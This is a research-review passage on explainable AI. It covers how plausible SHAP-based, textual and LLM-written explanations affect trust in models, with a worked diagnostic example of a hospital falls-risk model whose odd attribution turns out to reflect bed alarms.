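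Participants found the inaccurate scores less expected than the accurate ones, and their average trust fell from 2.97 to 2.53 on a five-point scale. Their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 percentage points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. In the researchers' analysis, violated expectations account for 5.3 of the additional 12.3 points. This division is uncertain because participants said how expected a score was only after giving their own rating. Some may have called a score unexpected because they had just disagreed with it.

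The implausible charts did not make people more suspicious. Participants who saw them found the inaccurate scores about as unexpected as participants without charts did, and gave ratings closer to those scores. The difference in ratings was small and came from an exploratory analysis. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that seeing any explanation may have raised participants' confidence in the prediction more than the explanation's implausible content lowered it. Their experiment can't separate these effects because no participant saw an inaccurate score with a plausible chart. The shifted bars were also consistent with the low score, so participants who didn't check the bars against the CV may have read them as reasons for the score.

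## Can a plausible explanation win trust that a model does not deserve?

People may trust a model they would otherwise reject if its explanation leaves out the part they would object to. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this with a model for bail decisions, which predicts whether a defendant released before trial will flee or commit another crime.

They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should use or ignore. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model of readable if-then rules that did the opposite. One rule classed African American men who paid no rent as risky.

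They also wrote three explanations of the model, each a different set of if-then rules that gave nearly the same predictions as the model. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's predictions | Share who trusted the model |
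|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Participants' reasons mainly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The percentages fit this, because adding the two features the students wanted made almost no difference while race and gender were still there. With about ten people in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% could not.

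An explanation can match 98% of a model's predictions without mentioning race because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani describe an extreme case in which two features are always equal, so an explanation can cite the one the model ignores and still match every prediction. Matching predictions is therefore a weak test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed only correlations, but most still trusted the model.

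The students presumably objected to race because they thought a court should not use it, rather than because they doubted it could predict anything. Hiding a feature that is merely strange may also preserve trust, given doctors' preference for plausible explanations, but this experiment didn't test that. Because no group judged the model without an explanation, the experiment shows that an explanation can prevent a loss of trust by hiding a feature, but not that a plausible explanation earns more trust than none. In the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, sensible explanations did not make a system seem more accurate than labels alone did.

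Six other students could ask for separate rules for each race or gender, for example, and only one of them trusted the model. The group was very small, but the result suggests that letting people choose what to look at makes concealment harder.

The explanations in this experiment were rules, but someone who controls a model can also manipulate the outputs of SHAP and LIME.

### How prose can reverse a surprising contribution

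An odd attribution can also disappear unintentionally. Most loan applicants don't know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means, so developers have begun using large language models to turn SHAP values into prose. The language model typically receives the person's features, the prediction and the features with the largest SHAP values, and writes a short explanation of the decision. The European Union's AI Act adds to the demand for these explanations by giving people a right to a clear explanation of some high-risk decisions.

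Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how well five language models do this. They took 100 people from each of four public datasets (credit, employment, school performance and law school admission), all of whom a random forest had classified unfavourably. Each language model received the three features with the largest SHAP values, including their signs, and had to explain the decision. Another language model extracted the claims from each narrative so the researchers could compare them with the SHAP values. The table shows how often the narratives gave the right direction for a feature's contribution.

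| Language model | Correct direction, credit data | Correct direction, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

In the credit data, three features sounded unfavourable but counted in an applicant's favour: no checking account, no savings or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. These features accounted for 43% of the direction errors in that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

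In 86% of the errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this with 51% to 59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had already proposed automatic measures of such narratives' accuracy. According to Van den Bulck and colleagues, that work also found that language models "correct" counterintuitive signs.

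An invented loan application shows what the reader loses. Suppose a lender's model has a baseline risk of 0.30 and gives an applicant a risk of 0.40, high enough for a refusal. The SHAP values are +0.15 for the length of the loan, +0.05 for its size and −0.10 for having no checking account. A loan officer who sees the −0.10 may wonder why having no account should lower the risk. Perhaps these applicants have accounts at another bank, or perhaps a clerk used the wrong code. Looking into it might reveal a fault in the data or something the officer didn't know about borrowers.

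Now suppose a language model writes that the loan was long and large and that the lack of a checking account was a further concern. All three reasons are plausible and seem to support the refusal, so the officer has nothing to question. The decision also looks better supported than it was, because the lack of a checking account counted against refusal. The applicant may open a checking account before applying again, although the SHAP values give no reason to think this would help. The language model's explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the reverse of the SHAP chart.

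Someone with the numbers could catch the error by adding them up, since 0.15, 0.05 and −0.10 sum to the difference between the baseline and the score only if the last one is negative. Prose explanations usually don't include the numbers needed for this check.

Some errors in the experiment seem to have occurred because none of the top features supported the decision. For a third of the students in the school data, the model had assigned remedial classes even though all three top features pointed towards passing. This can happen because a predicted failure risk of only 10% was enough for remedial classes, and a student's risk can exceed that threshold while still being below the baseline. Two of the language models then presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that their records showed past "challenges".

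The language models sometimes added plausible reasons that the predictive model could not have used. The random forest for the school data had no access to students' health, and the prompt included this information. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 27.9% of narratives for students whose health was poor, and in nearly half of its mentions of health, it wrote that health affected the outcome.

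These errors affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, having one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives. Women were more likely than men to have experience in that range, so the narratives gave the right direction of the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men.

Van den Bulck and colleagues did not show the narratives to any readers, so the effect on trust is an inference. The errors also occurred mostly in cheaper models, and better language models may largely eliminate them. But a bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data may still encounter them.

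Programs can also check the prose against the SHAP values. In the system described in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one program extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative. Another compares these with the SHAP table and instructs the language model to correct any mistakes. This would put the surprising sign back into the text, where a reader could question it, but it would not show whether the SHAP values themselves are sensible.

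### Accurate prose about unreliable predictions

A prose explanation may give readers false reassurance even when it reports the SHAP values correctly. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied an XGBoost model that predicts the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris, mainly from its use in the previous seven weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values into prose and then acted as judges in place of human readers.

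In one experiment, the judges decided whether each prediction was reliable. In half of the cases, the researchers had replaced the household's recent consumption with figures that did not suit the season, low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. The predictive model and SHAP then ran on these false figures, so the attributions correctly described predictions that were unreliable estimates of real consumption. All judges saw the features, the SHAP values and the model's usual accuracy, and some also saw the prose.

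| Inputs | Judged reliable without prose | Judged reliable with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Abnormal | 70.0% | 85.0% |

The judges therefore detected 30% of the unreliable predictions without the prose and only 15% with it. Even without the prose they did poorly, although they could see the abnormal figures. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the prose made strange inputs seem sensible. The language model's narratives did not serve as a warning, even when a household was using very little electricity in winter.

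The prose seems to have made the judges more accepting in general. By the paper's estimates, it roughly tripled the odds that a judge would call a prediction reliable, for both normal and abnormal inputs, although the estimate for normal inputs was not statistically significant on its own. This did no harm when the prediction was reliable, but it halved the rate at which judges detected unreliable predictions.

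Another experiment tested whether the content of the prose mattered. The judges estimated how large the prediction's error was and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Some saw no prose, some saw the prose for that prediction, and some saw prose written for a different week.

| Prose shown | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Text for this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
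| Text for a different prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither text improved accuracy significantly, and the wrong text raised confidence by about two thirds as much as the right one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raises confidence. The evidence for this is weak, and the halved detection rate is a stronger result. The increases in confidence were at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the one from the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In a similar experiment, adding prose to the SHAP values and accuracy figures did not raise confidence significantly (p = 0.62).

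The judges in both experiments were language models, so neither experiment shows how people would react. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more susceptible to fluent text, but they did not test this. Both judges were more than a year old when the paper appeared, and newer models might detect an impossible winter.

### Clinicians and wrong advice on chest X-rays

Experiments with people have mostly used medical images, with heat maps or written text as explanations instead of SHAP values. The 85 doctors and medical students in the study by Kayser and colleagues had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, and a model suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia. For 20 images they saw only the suggestion, and for the other 60 they also saw a saliency map, a written explanation or both.

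Participants liked the written explanations best. They estimated that the model was 17% less accurate with saliency maps than with text, although the same classifier made all the suggestions and the researchers had fixed its accuracy. But averaged over all images, the participants' own accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

The differences appeared when the suggestion was wrong, with participants who had text alone 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with saliency maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Text was most harmful when radiologists had rated it highly. A high rating in these cases meant that the text correctly described signs relevant to the suggested disease, even though the patient did not have that disease. Such text made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the model than no explanation did.

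Text also made participants less inclined to reject a correct suggestion when its explanation was poor, so in these cases they were 6.6 points more accurate than participants given saliency maps. This resembles the general shift among the language-model judges. Overall, participants agreed with the model 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% in the other conditions.

Showing a saliency map next to the text reduced the harm. Participants who saw both did best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion. This benefit remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, though some of the study's other effects did not. A map may help because the reader can compare it with the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the lung and the map highlights the shoulder, a clinician has a reason to look again.

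### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

The largest of these studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the study, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images with and without a model's advice, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Different groups saw different explanations, including text from a language model that could analyse images. The table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

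| What came with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They rarely mentioned signs that were plainly absent, but they often cited vague criteria that a layperson could see in almost any mole. For example, when the model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation was that one half did not match the other. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the model was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

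Yet lay people gained more overall from written explanations (7.7 points) than from the prediction and confidence score alone (4.8 points). The model was right 83% of the time and the participants only about 70% of the time without it, so they did better on average by following it more often. If the effects in the table stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would help more than the confidence score alone whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. Below that, the extra harm from wrong advice would outweigh the extra benefit from right advice. Greater trust was therefore justified for this model as a whole but not for its wrong predictions, which the explanations did little to help people identify.

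The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. The model's advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu, the lead author, told Columbia that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

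That account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Physicians started out right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall much less than the public's, which started at about 70%. A physician who would have been wrong anyway and switches to the model's wrong diagnosis shows no drop in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues addressed the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians. Participants counted as deferential if they answered correctly only when the model was right. Someone who ignored the model but could not diagnose the few images it got wrong would also fit this definition, so the measure partly reflects skill. The results are consistent with experience protecting people from bad advice, but they do not isolate that effect.

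The X-ray study is another reason not to assume that clinicians are immune. Its participants also had medical training, and convincing text still drew them towards wrong findings. They only had to say whether a suggested finding was present, whereas the physicians in the skin study had to make their own diagnoses. People may find it easier to accept a plausible explanation of someone else's answer than to give up their own.

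Whether people see the model's advice before or after making their own diagnosis may matter for a similar reason. Half of the participants in the skin study diagnosed first, and the others saw the advice first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. With roughly 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of about four people, and the order had no significant effect on final accuracy overall. Zewe nevertheless reports the suggestion that systems should ask users for their own diagnosis before offering one.

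## How can one find out why an attribution looks wrong?

When an attribution looks wrong, the problem may lie in the calculation, the data, the model or the expert's judgment, and the SHAP chart can look the same in every case. A series of checks can narrow down the cause, starting with the easiest, because a wrong unit or a badly filled gap in the data would make the later checks pointless.

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
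|---|---|---|
| Baseline, units, coding, missing values | Correcting one of them removes the oddity | A misread chart or an error in the data |
| Repeat SHAP on the same model | The value moves a lot | Sampling noise |
| Compare interventional and conditional SHAP | Only the conditional value is non-zero | The model ignores the feature, which stands in for a related one |
| | Only the interventional value looks odd | Unrealistic combinations of values, or a relation among features |
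| Retrain several times | The sign or rank changes | Interchangeable features, or too little data |
| Measure the association with the outcome | It agrees with the attribution | The expert's expectation does not fit these records |
| | None alone, but some once related features are known | A suppressor, or something that looks like one |
| | None either way | The model has probably fitted noise |
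| Retrain without the feature | Worse at home and elsewhere | The feature carries information that holds beyond the training data |
| | Worse at home, better elsewhere | A shortcut |
| | No difference anywhere | Other features carry the same information, or there was none |

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates a patient's chance of falling during their stay. It uses two yes/no features: whether a nurse rated the patient as unsteady, and whether the record mentions a previous fall. The model reproduces the fall rates among 10,000 past patients.

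| Patients | Number | Falls during the stay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, no previous fall | 6,500 | 130 | 2% |
| Steady, previous fall | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Unsteady, no previous fall | 1,500 | 270 | 18% |
| Unsteady, previous fall | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |

### Recording the expectation first

Before showing anyone a SHAP value, an analyst asks five nurses whether patients with a previous fall are more likely to fall again. The analyst also asks whether this holds among equally unsteady patients, because a feature's association with the outcome can reverse when other features are held constant. All five nurses answer yes to both questions. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used a similar survey in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asking five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect a prostate cancer patient's chance of survival if the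 other features stayed the same.

People who see the result first can easily find a reason for it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed data scientists about an income model. One respondent approved of the model's higher scores for widowed people, reasoning that they might have inherited assets.

The nurses then see the SHAP values for an unsteady patient with a previous fall. The score is 0.06, just above the baseline of 0.05. But the previous fall contributes −0.057, which contradicts what all five nurses wrote down.

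### Checking the calculation

The analyst confirms that the values are on the probability scale and that a 1 in the data means a previous fall. The baseline is the average over all patients. When the reference set includes only unsteady patients, it is 0.12 and the previous fall gets −0.06, so the choice of baseline does not explain the minus sign.

In 400 of the 8,000 records without a previous fall, the field was blank and the software had filled in "no". These patients resemble the others marked "no", and leaving them out changes the value only to −0.056. Filled-in values can do much more harm. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners in their data with 38, the average age, the model's predictions spiked at 38.

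Next, the analyst compares the two SHAP variants.

| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Unsteady | 0.156 | 0.120 |
| Previous fall | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Both | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| **SHAP value of unsteadiness** | **+0.067** | **+0.040** |
| **SHAP value of the previous fall** | **−0.057** | **−0.030** |

The interventional value is not zero, so the model uses the feature. Every combination occurs in at least 500 records, so unrealistic combinations are not the cause.

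These values are exact because the model has only two features. When software estimates them from a sample, repeating the calculation on the same model is a useful check before retraining. Caraker and colleagues did this for a neural network trained on the breast tumour data. Drawing new reference samples of 50 cases made 11% of the feature pairs unstable, and samples of 200 cases reduced this to 4%. Retraining the network made 87% unstable.

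The analyst then trains five more models on random resamples of the hospital's records, since a new seed alone may change nothing. The attribution for the previous fall is between −0.049 and −0.063 in all five, so the negative sign is not an accident of training. Each model should be explained on the same patients. In the breast tumour data, 162 of 435 feature pairs looked unstable when the test patients changed with each model, but only 102 did when the patients stayed the same.

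To find out which of two correlated features matters more, Caraker and colleagues recommend first running their test for ties on five models, then averaging at least 25 models if the features tie. The test's threshold of 1.96 standard errors is lenient for only five models. If the differences are normally distributed, two equally important features would appear different about 12% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

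### Checking the data

A previous fall alone does not help the hospital predict who will fall, because the rate is 5% both among patients with one (100 of 2,000) and among those without (400 of 8,000). Among unsteady patients, however, the rate is 6% for those with a previous fall and 18% for those without. With more features, the analyst would fit a regression that included the correlated ones, or compare patients who matched on them.

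A suppressor would produce this pattern. An analyst who stopped here might tell the nurses that the model is sound and that they missed a relation between the two features.

The last check is to retrain the model without previous falls as an input and test both versions at this hospital and at another one. In this example, the second hospital has the same mix of patients and the same fall rates for patients without a previous fall, but its rates for patients with a previous fall are 4% if they are steady and 24% if they are unsteady.

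| | With the feature | Without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, first hospital | 0.749 | 0.721 |
| AUC, second hospital | 0.766 | 0.775 |
| Predicted risk, unsteady with a previous fall | 6% | 12% |
| Actual rate in this group, first hospital | 6% | 6% |
| Actual rate in this group, second hospital | 24% | 24% |

Accuracy at the first hospital would drop whether the removed feature was a suppressor, a genuine risk factor or a shortcut that works locally, so one can't conclude much from the drop. The results from the second hospital are more informative because they show poor calibration in the disputed group, where the model predicts that 6% of patients will fall and 24% actually do. AUC alone would hardly have raised concern, since the full model scores higher at the second hospital than at the first.

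### What the checks cannot tell apart

At least three explanations fit the first hospital's records equally well. Nurses may be quicker to rate patients as unsteady when they know about a previous fall, so that many of these patients walk quite well. The previous fall would then correct the nurses' rating, much as a suppressor variable does. Alternatively, patients who have fallen before may take more care, or staff may watch them more closely.

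All three are compatible with the same data, model and SHAP values. They differ in what would happen if the hospital stopped watching these patients, so retraining the model on the hospital's records cannot show which is right. As Haufe and colleagues argue, whether a feature is a cause, an effect or a suppressor depends on the process that generated the data.

The second hospital's results support the third story but don't prove it, because nurses there might rate unsteadiness differently. So the analyst asks the ward manager, who explains that for the past year everyone with a recorded fall has had a bed alarm and hourly checks. The second hospital has no such rule. In records from before the rule, 48 of 200 unsteady patients with a previous fall fell again, also 24%.

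The model has learned the effect of the alarms. Its SHAP value is faithful and its predictions are accurate under current care. The nurses are also right that a previous fall raises the risk for patients without an alarm. Using the scores to decide who needs an alarm would therefore be dangerous. If the hospital removed the alarms and checks from the 1,500 unsteady patients with a previous fall because their scores were low, it could expect about 360 of them to fall instead of 90. If the second hospital had followed the same rule, the model would have passed every numerical check.

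### Do trained users investigate?

Kaur and colleagues tested whether data scientists notice such problems. They interviewed six data scientists about the faults they meet at work, planted examples of these faults in census data on income, and watched 11 others examine a model trained on the data. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had a transparent model with similar charts. They gave participants credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any request for more tests.

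| Planted problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages had the average value, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

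The researchers asked directly about the first problem, and participants could answer without a chart. For the last four, which participants had to find in the data or the charts, the success rate was only 25%. One participant said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test used the same altered data, so the agreement did not rule out a problem.

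The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for use and were no more likely to voice suspicions about it. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model ready to deploy. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a chart of a single prediction measured.

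People with more experience of machine learning were less confident in the explanations. The paper calls this correlation strong, but at −0.17 it is weak. Participants had no stake in the outcome, and those in the survey couldn't run their own tests, so data scientists may be more careful with their own models. Still, the results are a good reason to make the checks routine instead of relying on someone to become suspicious.

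### Dropping the feature

Removing the previous-fall feature from the hospital's model eliminates the odd attribution but only part of the danger. For an unsteady patient with a previous fall, the predicted risk rises from 6% to 12%, but the risk without an alarm is 24%. It would be better to retrain the model on records of patients who had no alarm, such as those from the second hospital. As with asthma and pneumonia, the first hospital's recent records can't show the risk without an alarm.

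If the feature had been a true suppressor, dropping it would have reduced accuracy, and the only benefit would have been a more plausible-looking chart. A milder option is to reduce the influence of disputed rules without deleting them. The study of children on ventilators did this, but it brought only a small gain at the second unit.

### Forcing the effect to run in one direction

A monotonicity constraint prevents a model's output from falling, or from rising, as a chosen feature rises and the other features stay the same. Tree-based programs enforce it by rejecting splits that would break the rule. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured the loss in predictive performance from such constraints on five public credit datasets with three gradient-boosting programs. The table shows the average relative loss of AUC and the relative increase in the Brier score, which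 is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For the last column, Koklev used only XGBoost and reversed every constraint.

| Dataset | Constrained features | AUC loss | Brier increase | AUC loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| German Credit | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
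| Taiwan Credit | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |

The Lending Club result is the most realistic, because the models were trained on loans issued up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. But Koklev constrained only features whose direction was clear from economic reasoning and confirmed by the training data. The small losses in performance were therefore found where experts and data already agree on the general trend, and the constraint only smooths out local dips.

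The prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues is similar. It used records of 85,432 patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. An unconstrained XGBoost model sometimes predicted a better chance of survival for patients at a later stage than for patients at an earlier one. The researchers then forced the predicted chance of survival to fall as any of nine features, including age and tumour stage, increased, in line with the clinicians' answers. The AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained models were more accurate, while constraints that contradicted the clinicians made predictions worse.

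Six clinicians also compared SHAP charts from constrained and unconstrained models for 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed. The odds that they preferred the constrained model rose by about a third for each unit of difference between the two sets of SHAP values (p = 0.031). This suggests that clinicians can recognise the more plausible model when the difference is large. The result doesn't show that the constrained model predicts better, and the analysis did not account for each clinician having judged 36 patients.

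The nurses want a previous fall to raise the risk in the falls model, but among unsteady patients in the hospital's records, 18% of those without a previous fall went on to fall, compared with 6% of those with one. The closest model that the constraint allows gives both groups a risk of 12%, the same as dropping the feature did. The constraint lowers AUC by nearly 4% in relative terms, more than properly directed constraints did on any of Koklev's datasets.

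How much a constraint worsens the model's fit to the data is therefore useful for diagnosis. If the expert's version fits just as well, the odd pattern was probably noise. A much worse fit means the records contain a real pattern that someone needs to explain before removing it.

A constraint also doesn't guarantee a plausible SHAP value. The linear capital gain model would satisfy such a constraint, yet a below-average gain had a negative SHAP value.

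### Using a transparent model

People can read a transparent model directly, which removes the causes that lie in the attribution method, such as sampling noise and the choice between SHAP variants. A transparent model isn't necessarily less accurate. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, its test accuracy was 0.907, compared with 0.904 for the model that SHAP explained. Survey participants with the transparent model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP, and they had less confidence in the model when the feature names were scrambled. The planted problems were still hard to see, and the participant who accepted the spike at 38 was using the transparent model.

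Causes that lie in the data remain even when the model is transparent. Haufe and colleagues note that a suppressor makes a linear model's coefficients as easy to misread as SHAP values. The falls model is just four rates in a table, which is about as transparent as a model can be. The table shows that the model assigns 6% to unsteady patients with a previous fall, but it doesn't include the bed alarms.

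### Training a model to give plausible explanations

Explanation-guided training uses people's judgement of what matters to guide a model as it learns. The program minimises the usual classification error plus λ times a penalty, where λ sets how much the guidance counts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tested four such penalties on images. The researchers pasted clothing from one public dataset (Fashion-MNIST) onto photographs from another (CIFAR-10). They added one of three shortcuts (a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image) and trained models to recognise the clothing. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images.

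| Penalty | What it trains the model to do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Recognise the clothing with the background removed | Accuracy up by as much as 4.8 points on average |
| Uncertainty | Avoid a confident answer when the clothing is covered | Rarely helped |
| Invariance | Keep the attribution off the background | Plausibility up by as much as 14 points on average for this penalty and the next, accuracy by at most 1.6 |
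| Alignment | Match the attribution to the outline of the clothing | See Invariance |

Accuracy here is measured on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class. Plausibility is the share of the attribution that falls on the clothing. For each penalty, the researchers reported results for the value of λ that did best on these same test images, so the gains in accuracy are probably a little overstated.

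To see what the models relied on, the researchers tested them on the clothing alone and then on the shortcut alone. Sufficiency shifted the models towards the clothing most clearly, especially when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly predictive background. It worked less well for the tint, which remains when the background is removed. Yet Sufficiency improved plausibility only modestly, while Invariance and Alignment improved it most but changed the models' behaviour less reliably. The plausibility of an explanation therefore did not reliably indicate how much a model used the shortcut.

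Faithfulness sometimes fell while other measures improved. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency made the model more accurate and less reliant on the shortcut, but explanations from all six methods tested, including SHAP, became less faithful. With a corner square that matched 95% of the time, combining all four penalties improved accuracy and plausibility and reduced reliance on the shortcut, but faithfulness again fell. The researchers suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the clothing more than the model's behaviour had.

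These results come from artificial images with known shortcuts, and the paper tests no tabular data. Even on images, the gains in plausibility were weaker and less consistent for SHAP than for saliency maps, because the penalties acted on saliency maps during training. For tabular data, the nearest equivalent of Sufficiency is to train without the suspect feature, which corrected only part of the error in the falls model.
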